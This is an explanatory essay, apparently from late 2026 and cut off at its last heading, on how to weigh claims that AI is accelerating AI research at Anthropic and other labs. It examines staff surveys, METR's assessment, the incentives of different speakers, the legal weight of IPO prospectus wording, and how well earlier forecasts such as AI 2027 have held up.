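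Taken literally, the figure means that someone using this model does a year's work in a month. If that were true of research as a whole, Anthropic should have made very large gains by the autumn, unless something else was holding the work back. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the polls.

METR still gives the polls some weight. In the passage that thezvi quotes, it calls interviews and surveys "challenging to interpret" but "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace of progress. That is weak support for a doubling, because answers of 5 or 20 might have been consistent with it too.

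### Why self-reports still count for something

Staff estimates still have some value despite the results of the 2025 trial. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that gathering the views of employees, managers and leaders, probably through a survey, is currently among the best ways to assess how much faster a lab's staff effectively work. METR also values surveys because they are cheap and easy to run inside a lab.

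The Redwood Research article also shows why it matters who answers. Its author thought that reasonably well-informed employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the gain from Mythos Preview closer to 1.5 than to 4. This is one outsider's impression, but it fits METR's advice to define the question more carefully and to ask managers or people who study productivity.

Developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI made them 1.25 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.80), but the true figure was about 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19), so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would bring October's figure down from 12 to 8. If the staff were also reporting speed when they should have reported value, correcting for the gap between the two in METR's survey would bring the 8 down to roughly 4 or 5.

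None of these results is an estimate of the real uplift, because the corrections come from other people using other tools. But they show that the errors METR has measured so far are too small to reduce a reported uplift of 12 to no gain. For the real uplift to be close to 1, the errors would have to be much larger, or the respondents a very unusual group.

The rise over time is also informative, because if people always exaggerate by the same factor, a doubling in what they report reflects a real doubling. Exaggeration could have grown along with excitement inside the company, and changes in method between surveys could also account for some of the rise. But the combined error would have had to grow sixfold in less than a year to explain the whole increase from 2 in November 2025 to 12 in October 2026. It seems more likely that a good part of the rise is real, although nobody can say how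 much.

Some evidence doesn't rely on people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. Under each of the standard economic models he tried, this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher effectively gets done. The result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

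Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. This avoids the common mistake of crediting AI with the output of people who were already more productive. But the employees may have adopted a tool just when they had a lot of work suited to it. Also, more code, closed sales or processed contracts need not mean better research.

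### What interviews can add

Interviews are a poor way to measure how much AI speeds up research, but a reasonable way to learn how researchers divide the work with it. A researcher may not know whether AI has made them twice or five times as fast, but they usually know whether they or the model came up with an experiment, and who noticed when it went wrong.

In the August 2025 study, Anthropic's technical staff said they most often used Claude to find faults in code and to understand existing code. Some also worried about losing depth of expertise. By autumn 2026, METR was interviewing about 15 key staff as part of its assessment. They said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change. Both sets of interviews were at one company, and METR's left out topics that Anthropic considered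 especially sensitive. Still, the answers match what the labs say about people continuing to direct the work, and they are easier to believe than the 12 because they don't require anyone to imagine a year without AI.

### Questions for any speaker

**Which models has the speaker used?** Someone who left Anthropic in June 2026 never used the finished versions of the three models that completed training between July and October. Their impressions could be honest and well informed but several months out of date, which matters when reported gains double between summer and autumn. A current employee may have used the newest model for only a few days.

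**What data are they relying on?** A speaker may be drawing on their own working day, a chart that circulated in a meeting, or a full set of internal records. METR saw surveys broken down by team, spending on agents over time, and measures of how efficient the company's algorithms had become. Few employees are likely to have studied all of these together. An engineer who has seen only their own team's work can describe that team well but may be wrong about the company as a whole.

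**What are they comparing with?** The staff polls compared work with AI to work without any AI, so their figures include gains from years ago and can be high even when nothing has changed lately. If AI made staff 6 times as productive in the summer and 12 times as productive in October, their productivity doubled over that period.

**Who has checked the claim, and on what terms?** Independent checks are possible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes how METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. In the autumn Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data. If nobody outside the company has seen the evidence, a listener can still give weight to a speaker's account of what a model did,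 but should give much less to their estimate of how much time it saved.

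## Weigh the speaker's interests

A speaker who has seen good data may still have reasons to describe it in a particular way. How much a statement is worth as evidence depends on whether the speaker would have made it even if it were false.

Suppose a lab would announce "AI is speeding up our research" 95% of the time if this were true and 80% of the time if it were false, because the announcement helps with hiring and fundraising either way. A listener who thought the chance was 50% should then raise it only to about 54% (95 ÷ 175). Now suppose another statement is so awkward for the lab that the lab would make it 30% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false. Hearing that statement should raise the same listener's estimate to about 91% (30 ÷ 33). The numbers are invented, but they show why a reluctant admission can outweigh many proud announcements.

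### Cheap talk and costly statements

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled cheap talk by a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and wants the listener to believe something a little different from the truth. In their model, cheap talk can still convey some information, but only imprecisely.

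Suppose a lab's true speed-up is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, and the lab wants outsiders to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. If outsiders took exact figures at face value, the lab would add 0.1 every time. Outsiders would learn to subtract it, and the lab would add more. Exact figures therefore can't stay credible, but a vaguer statement can. Under the usual assumption that both sides dislike an error in proportion to its square, the most the lab can credibly convey is whether the speed-up is below or above 1.3. Outsiders who hear "below" will guess 1.15, and those who hear "above" will guess 1.65. A lab at exactly 1.3 wants them to believe 1.4, which is midway between the two guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. A lab below 1.3 does better by saying "below". If the lab wanted outsiders to be wrong by 0.25 or more, they could learn nothing about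 the speed-up from what it told them.

Making a false statement is rarely as free of consequences as it is in the model, because a leak or a later result may expose it. But the model is still a reason to trust the general direction of an interested speaker's claims more than the exact figures.

Statements carry more weight when lying would have worse consequences for the speaker than telling the truth. Those consequences might be a lawsuit, a lost job or a safety duty that the company would rather avoid. They have to depend on whether the claim is true, or at least on whether the speaker believes it, since a sacrifice the speaker would have made anyway isn't evidence of either.

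### Who gains from which answer

In autumn 2026, Anthropic needed investors to expect very fast growth. On 10 November it set a price range of $70 to $78 for its shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The top of the range valued the company at about $1.02 trillion, so a 1% change in the price was worth about $10 billion to its owners. Anthropic had also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and had taken in $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

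Large claims also help companies recruit and lobby. Researchers want to work where the important things are happening, and lawmakers listen to companies that seem to know what is coming. Anthropic had its own draft bill in Congress, which would have overridden a good deal of state law on AI.

Speakers can also have reasons to make small claims. A lab that admits to a dramatic speed-up may attract regulators, frighten the public and show its rivals where to look. It may also owe more safety work under its own policy. Zinner explains that at Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research, this work includes recording critical AI development activity and using AI to look for security threats from people and models inside the company. But Anthropic lists the more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Crossing the threshold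 therefore burdens Anthropic, though much less than a promise to stop training would.

| Speaker | Reasons to claim a lot | Reasons to claim little | What would be costly to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | Share price, funding, hiring, influence on new laws | Safety duties, regulators, trade secrets, public alarm | That AI barely helps, just before a share sale |
| Staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Shares in the lab, the importance of their own work | Secrecy rules, loyalty | That their own employer is misleading the public |
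| Former employees | Attention, a new career in safety | Confidentiality agreements, shares they still own | Anything that costs them shares or future jobs |
| Outside evaluators | Donors and colleagues who worry about AI | Access, friendships, job prospects | Criticism of the lab that lets them in |
| Safety campaigners | Donations, attention, support for new laws | Embarrassment if a dated forecast fails | That progress is slower than they warned |
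| Sceptics with something to sell | Demand for AI products | Sales that a slowdown would hurt, or a rival technique of their own | That a competitor's approach is working |

**Lab leaders.** Amodei has defended Anthropic's record by listing what it gave up for safety. thezvi reprints his reply to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner who had criticised the company. Amodei writes that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He also mentions biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them, and business the company refused from Chinese-controlled firms. thezvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot through these choices, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

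These sacrifices are decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders think AI is dangerous, but almost no evidence of how fast its research is going. Holding back a model that is good at hacking makes sense whether research is running at 1.3 times its old pace or 3 times. Calvin's list, which he compiled as an accusation, includes a more relevant fact, Anthropic's heavy use of compute to speed up its own research. Chips that run the company's own agents can't serve paying customers, so the company presumably believes the agents are worth it, though it could be wrong.

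Some sacrifices are also smaller than they look. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He cited AI safety and called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". But they also report that market volatility had led other companies to delay their share sales, so OpenAI may have given up little by waiting.

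In November, OpenAI published data on its own research. On a measure similar to METR's main one, it found only a small increase in the rate of progress, Mother Jones reports. OpenAI was expected to sell shares by early 2027 and so had a strong reason to impress investors, which makes this modest result more credible than a claim of large gains would be. But a modest result also calms regulators, so reporting it wasn't entirely against OpenAI's interests.

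*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement, asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its signatories say that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Staff from most of the major Western labs signed, as did chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Clark, himself an Anthropic co-founder.

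An employee risks little by signing something that the boss has also signed. The leaders may also have mixed motives, because a slowdown that binds everyone would protect whoever is ahead. The signatures do show that people at competing labs share the belief, so it isn't confined to one company's marketing department. But "could be close" is a weak claim, even with a thousand signatures.

**Former employees.** Someone who quits over safety gives up a salary and sometimes unvested shares, so they probably mean what they say. But they could still be wrong about the pace of research, which they may have seen from only one team. Former employees who still own shares also gain if the company's value rises.

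**Outside evaluators.** METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, but it accepts access and free model use from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its people move in the same circles as the labs' staff. Mother Jones notes that one co-author of METR's autumn report on Anthropic turned down a job offer from the company during the project. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to step aside.

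All this could make METR too gentle with its hosts, so its criticism of them counts for more than its praise. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what it had thought before Anthropic promised changes. But METR also has an incentive to find rapid acceleration, because it exists due to worries about dangerous AI and such a finding makes its work look more urgent. Thezvi points out that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, which is evidence against this second bias.

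**Safety campaigners.** After METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". A fast takeoff would vindicate his best-known work, so he has an obvious interest in predicting one. But he named a year, so people will be able to tell if he was wrong, which puts his reputation at more risk than an undated warning would.

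Campaigners' alarm is also easy to count twice. Mother Jones quotes several alarmed people in the small world of AI safety and calls the METR report the most influential new evidence behind the alarm. Ten people's reactions to one report should count as one piece of evidence, plus whatever each of them has seen separately.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia sells chips to the labs and was among the partners due to buy Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private placement. A belief in fast progress would help the company, but a slowdown could hurt it. Huang could therefore oppose a slowdown even if he believed AI research was accelerating, so his opposition is poor evidence that it isn't.

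A sceptic's argument may also be sound whatever their motives. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points to METR's ties to the industry and the timing of the share sale. He also argues that models can improve at tasks with automatically checkable answers without improving at everything else research requires. A speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something, but readers can evaluate this second argument without knowing anything about Salvaggio.

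### Anthropic's wording from August to November

A lab that wants to impress investors without taking on new safety duties has an incentive to describe its progress as remarkable but just short of the threshold for those duties. Anthropic's public statement in August fits this pattern, although the company may also have believed it.

In its August risk report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". It was less sure than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also reported signs of acceleration, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted. It told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by ...".

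The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above 2 seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator, a measure that moves before finished models' scores do, implied a speed-up of 1.97. The group suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

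The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally true of a speed-up of 1.97, but it would also describe a speed-up of 1.4. Readers therefore couldn't tell that the company was within a rounding error of its own threshold, which was the most important thing to know. Anthropic did have a reason for leaning downwards, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations also leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, when the report's coverage ended.

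A speaker could also make Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic system, sound ordinary or like a leap by choosing which of the report's measures to quote. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of the released Mythos 5 on the company's capabilities index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, points out another such choice. The report's data show capabilities growing faster than a straight line, but the company concludes that it hasn't met its definition of a doubling.

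Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* of 1 September 2026, which covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that the new model was still well below the company's human researchers. More statements soon followed.

| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Brinsa |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just under 2, possibly more | Brinsa |
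| 1 September | System card, Mythos 5.1 | The model's effect on research speed is "in line with current trends" | Anthropic |
| 22 September | System card, Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 | thezvi |
| By 5 November | System card, Haiku 5.5 | A speed-up of 1.7 | Infobae |
| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards | Zinner |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before | Zinner |
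| 9 November | System card, Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Zinner |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress | Zinner |

METR calculated the 1.97 from a private leading indicator covering the period to mid-July, while the later 1.7 came from models' scores, so the difference between them doesn't show that research slowed down between July and September. The statements of 9 and 10 November are also compatible, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

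The prospectus's wording changed from "might notice only afterwards" to "met" in fifteen days. Anthropic's research can hardly have changed that much in two weeks, so something else must explain most of the change. METR had ended its work at the company on 29 October and published on 5 November, which may have pushed Anthropic to decide. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. That suggests an internal assessment may also have finished around then. Lawyers probably had views on the wording too. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these contributed.

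Anthropic also didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its redactions kept METR from reporting the company's forecasts. Outsiders therefore know what Anthropic determined but have little they can use to check it.

### What the law adds to a prospectus

A prospectus deserves more trust than a blog post because false statements in it can be very expensive. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, took effect with a false statement of a material fact or an omission that made it misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive. The company has almost no defence, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves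 by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

Companies get less legal protection than usual for forecasts they make in an initial public offering. A 1995 law shields forward-looking statements by companies that already report to the market from many private lawsuits, if the companies label the statements as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this "safe harbour", so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for what it told buyers in November about future models. Courts may still take a company's warnings into account under an older doctrine.

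In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, so a company isn't liable for every forecast that fails. It can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis and the omission would mislead a reasonable investor. Anthropic's determination of 10 November is largely an opinion about the future, so the law gives good reason to think that Anthropic believed it and had some basis for it, but much weaker reason to think that it is true.

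Risk warnings are different, because lawyers tend to include every danger they can. Buyers may sue if a company fails to mention a danger and the share price later collapses, but nobody loses money because of a warning about a danger that never arrives. The main body of Anthropic's draft devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risks and 48 to describing the business, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The version the company filed in October had more than 90 pages of risks. They ranged from "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" to AI taxes and copyright disputes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

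A sentence in such a list that something "may" happen is therefore only slightly better evidence than a boast. The company would probably have included the danger of runaway AI whether it put the chance at 1% or 40%. "May imminently meet" is a little more informative, because a lawyer had no need to add "imminently" to a routine warning. "Have met" is more informative still, because it reports a decision the company made.

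On 2 November, Anthropic added that it had in the past not identified an acceleration until afterwards. This is probably the most believable of these statements. It has no value as advertising, since it tells investors that the company failed to notice something important about its own work. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to add it. US courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility, as a federal appeals court did in 2021 in a case about a privacy flaw at Google's parent company. If Anthropic had already missed an acceleration, warning only that it "may" miss one would have been risky.

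### Marketing or admission

Many people hear warnings about self-improving AI as advertising, a claim that the product is so powerful that even its makers fear it. The timing invites this reading. On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a share sale. Within days it published *When AI builds itself*, which warned of recursive self-improvement, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the prospectus effectively put the opportunity for AI at $40 trillion, a figure Anthropic reached by estimating the value of the world's knowledge work.

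The opposite reading is that such warnings hurt the company and that it gives them because it believes them. A commentary in The State of AI makes this case about an employee who left Anthropic before the share sale and about remarks by Hubinger, its alignment lead, which had produced headlines that there was "no plan". No bank selling the shares would want such headlines in the weeks before meeting investors, the commentary argues, and a lab that recruits people who take extinction seriously will sometimes produce people who act on it. That is persuasive about individual employees. It is less persuasive about essays by the chief executive, who chooses when to publish them. (Hubinger had also called the risk from current models low and placed his concern in future systems, a qualification that most headlines dropped.)

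The two readings predict different behaviour. If the warnings were marketing, we would expect Anthropic to round its speed-up upwards and publicise it widely. In August it did the reverse. In November the company decided that it had met the threshold, but Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The missing announcement is weaker evidence than it looks, because securities rules make companies careful about publicity during a share sale.

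If the warnings went against Anthropic's interest, the company should be willing to give something up to act on them. Its record is mixed. Anthropic let METR examine its data while preparing the sale, and McCandlish says it had begun arranging this earlier in the year. But it also heavily redacted the results. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, yet the company launched Opus 5.5 later that month and another new model on 9 November. He was asking the whole industry to slow down, and thezvi reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't do so alone. A company could hold that position sincerely, but it could also adopt it without giving anything up.

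Claims about danger and claims about speed should also be weighed separately. thezvi finds that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly, but makes faster self-improvement central to the business. This makes it harder to believe that Anthropic sells its shares by frightening people. The company may instead expect investors to like the acceleration and dislike the danger. If so, the prospectus's claims about speed deserve some of the suspicion that people usually reserve for the warnings, though the law limits how far the company can exaggerate them.

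What Anthropic does after the share sale is a better test. If the warnings mainly served the sale, they should fade or become vaguer once the money is in. If Anthropic believes them, it should publish the analysis McCandlish promised, with figures that outsiders can check, including any that disappoint investors. Repeating the November wording in later filings would not be evidence either way, because lawyers would keep it in both cases.

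## Check how earlier forecasts turned out

Anyone can compare a dated forecast with what happened, even when the speaker's motives are unclear. In March 2025, Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year.

To score a forecast, a listener needs its exact wording, a deadline, a criterion for deciding whether it came true, and someone to apply that criterion. The listener also has to count the speaker's failed forecasts, because someone who makes ten predictions and later quotes only the two that came true will look far-sighted.

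Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. Judged by Anthropic's own production code, his forecast was too early. By the company's count, Claude's share of that code was above 80% in May 2026, eight months after his deadline, and 90% in September, a year after it. His forecast would be off by less time under the looser count that Anthropic's leaders used.

It also helps to compare a forecast with a simpler one. Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been much further from the truth by May 2026 than Amodei's was. The most favourable cases met his one-year deadline. Mowshowitz, in *AI #149*, quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying around the end of 2025 that Claude had written every line of the 259 code changes he had landed in thirty days. But Cherny was unusually well placed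 to get that result because he had created the tool.

### Forecasts that companies judge for themselves

OpenAI says it has met Sam Altman's target of an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026. The company chose the definition and judged that its own system met it, so the claim may be true but is weaker evidence than a success confirmed by an outsider. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, and the company says it is "making strong progress", The Indian Express reported.

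Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In July 2026 he said that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. He gained little by admitting this, so his admission is fairly good evidence that his expectations were too high. It is weaker evidence about other labs, since he may mostly have had Meta's agents in mind.

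Anthropic made a larger forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave the company some credit for making a forecast at all, but wished it had been more precise and included intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. He worked out a testable version and gave it about a 6% chance. The deadline hasn't quite passed, but in September 2026 Anthropic still rated its newest model well below its human researchers.

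### Grading *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and an intelligence explosion follows in 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were later. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean that about four in five of the futures they considered plausible were slower.

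The group behind the scenario, now called the AI Futures Project, has since compared it with events. In spring 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the real pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, so a year in the scenario was taking about eighteen months (12 ÷ 0.65).

That average combines very different results. Second Thoughts pointed out that it mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the group's own scoring, the labs' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, but uplift had reached only 17%. The graders' side replied that revenue had since passed the prediction.

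In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. METR then published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario.

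Within a year, the grade for how much AI helps with research went from far behind the predicted schedule to ahead of it. Some of that change is probably real, since the models improved a lot in between. But the grades also use different measurements, and the November grade covers only one company.

Data from other companies suggest the opposite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their real work. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published anything as detailed. Both grades could therefore be right about the companies they cover.

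The AI Futures Project had also revised its forecast in December 2025, when its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant reason was that the group expected less of a speed-up from AI before that point. The speed-up then turned out to be higher than the group expected.

In November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scenario, published *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Marcus took this as vindication, but a year later Kokotajlo was again forecasting 2027. Marcus's own forecast, that AGI won't arrive during Donald Trump's second term, remains open until January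 2029.

Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but someone who revises often can nearly always point to a version that turned out right. A fair scorer therefore picks a date before looking at the result and scores the forecast as it stood on that date.

### Greenblatt's estimate for 2026

Some outsiders who took automated research seriously expected too little of it. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, while the researchers' own estimates averaged 4 times. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a 1.6-times productivity gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected for 2026.

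METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 for Anthropic in October, but would not have been surprised by 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. So his forecast was probably too low for Anthropic, though that conclusion relies on a report whose best evidence is secret. His forecast may be more accurate for OpenAI, which found only a small speed-up in its own data.

The table gives the state of each forecast in late November 2026.

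| Forecaster | Forecast | Result so far | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 and nearly all by March 2026 | Right direction, up to a year early for Anthropic's own production code | Anthropic counted the code |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | An AI mid-level engineer, probably in 2025 | Agents advanced more slowly than he expected | Zuckerberg |
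| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due, but looks likely to miss | Nobody yet |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | The pace of events in *AI 2027* | 65% of the pace in spring 2026, 70–90% in August, ahead on AI's contribution to research in November | Their own group |
| Altman, October 2025 | An "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
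| Marcus, November 2025 | No AGI before January 2029 | Open | Nobody yet |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | Progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast | Probably too low for Anthropic | METR's estimate, partly from secret data |
| Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, August 2026 | Under a 4% chance that AI speeds up progress by 1.7 or more in November | Seems to have happened at Anthropic | His own group, from METR's estimate |

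Lab leaders tended to expect particular abilities too early, but the independent forecasters who looked most closely at the speed of progress seem to have underestimated it in 2026. Discounting everything insiders say would have made readers more accurate about Zuckerberg's forecast but less accurate about the labs' statements that research was accelerating.

### What the outside panels expect

Panels of experts and forecasting platforms mostly give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, questioned a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026, along with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. AI Impacts, a research project, asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The figures from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, are from July 2026. The table compares these forecasts with the individual ones from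 August and with one by the researcher Ege Erdil, which Patel (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Condition | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| FRI's superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |
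| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines could take over every occupation | The same | 2116 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | None | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | A lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Labs go as fast as they technically can | November 2027 |
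| Halstead | The same | The same | January 2029 |
| Lifland | The same | The same | January 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | None given | 2040 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. AI Impacts asked the same group of researchers when machines could do every task and when they could take over every occupation. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though machines that could do every task could presumably take over every occupation. Quoting only one of these dates gives a one-sided picture of what the researchers predicted.

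Both forecasts also rest on conditions that make their dates earlier. FRI's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the median would be later without the condition. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows down on purpose, and they would also be later if they allowed for a real chance of a slowdown.

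The groups also disagree partly because of who joins them. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join a lab or spend months building a forecasting model, while many academic researchers work on problems where AI has changed less. News coverage is selective too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, but people whose forecasts haven't changed rarely make headlines.

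The groups also had different information. The FRI panel answered half a year before METR's report, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed answered before AI agents could do much useful programming. The independent forecasters follow the labs closely, but this means they depend on the claims someone may want them to check.

The simplest method in the August update shows how much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead took coding uplift, subtracted 1 so that no help counts as zero, and assumed that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift at which AI could replace a lab's software engineers at 20. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If he had instead started from 4, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, it would have to grow only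 from 3 to 19. That takes about 13 months and gives September 2027. (His overall median also drew on other methods.)

Believing one survey moves the predicted date by eight months. Kokotajlo also chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. When several forecasters agree, they may be relying on each other's judgment, or on that of Anthropic's staff.

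### Why skill with benchmarks doesn't carry over to takeoff

FRI has acknowledged that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating AI progress, judging by recent benchmark results. This is a good reason to expect the panel's next benchmark forecasts to be too low, and some reason to suspect that its 2050 date is too late. It is much weaker evidence about whether a takeoff is coming.

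Forecasters predict benchmark scores by extrapolating from many earlier results, and they can check their predictions within months. Forecasting a takeoff also requires estimating how much a better model speeds up research, and whether the faster research improves models quickly enough to keep progress accelerating. Nobody has seen this happen before, so forecasters have had no chance to learn from past mistakes in predicting it.

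As of early 2026, the *AI 2027* scenario had been fairly accurate about benchmarks, but its figure for uplift was about six times too high. A forecaster could also be too pessimistic about test scores and still be right that a shortage of chips will hold back the loop.

Research on AI forecasting systems supports the same conclusion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, these systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But when FRI tested AIs about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. Whether AI will set off a takeoff is closer to a conditional question, because the answer depends on chips, data and regulation.

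### Who changed their forecasts in November

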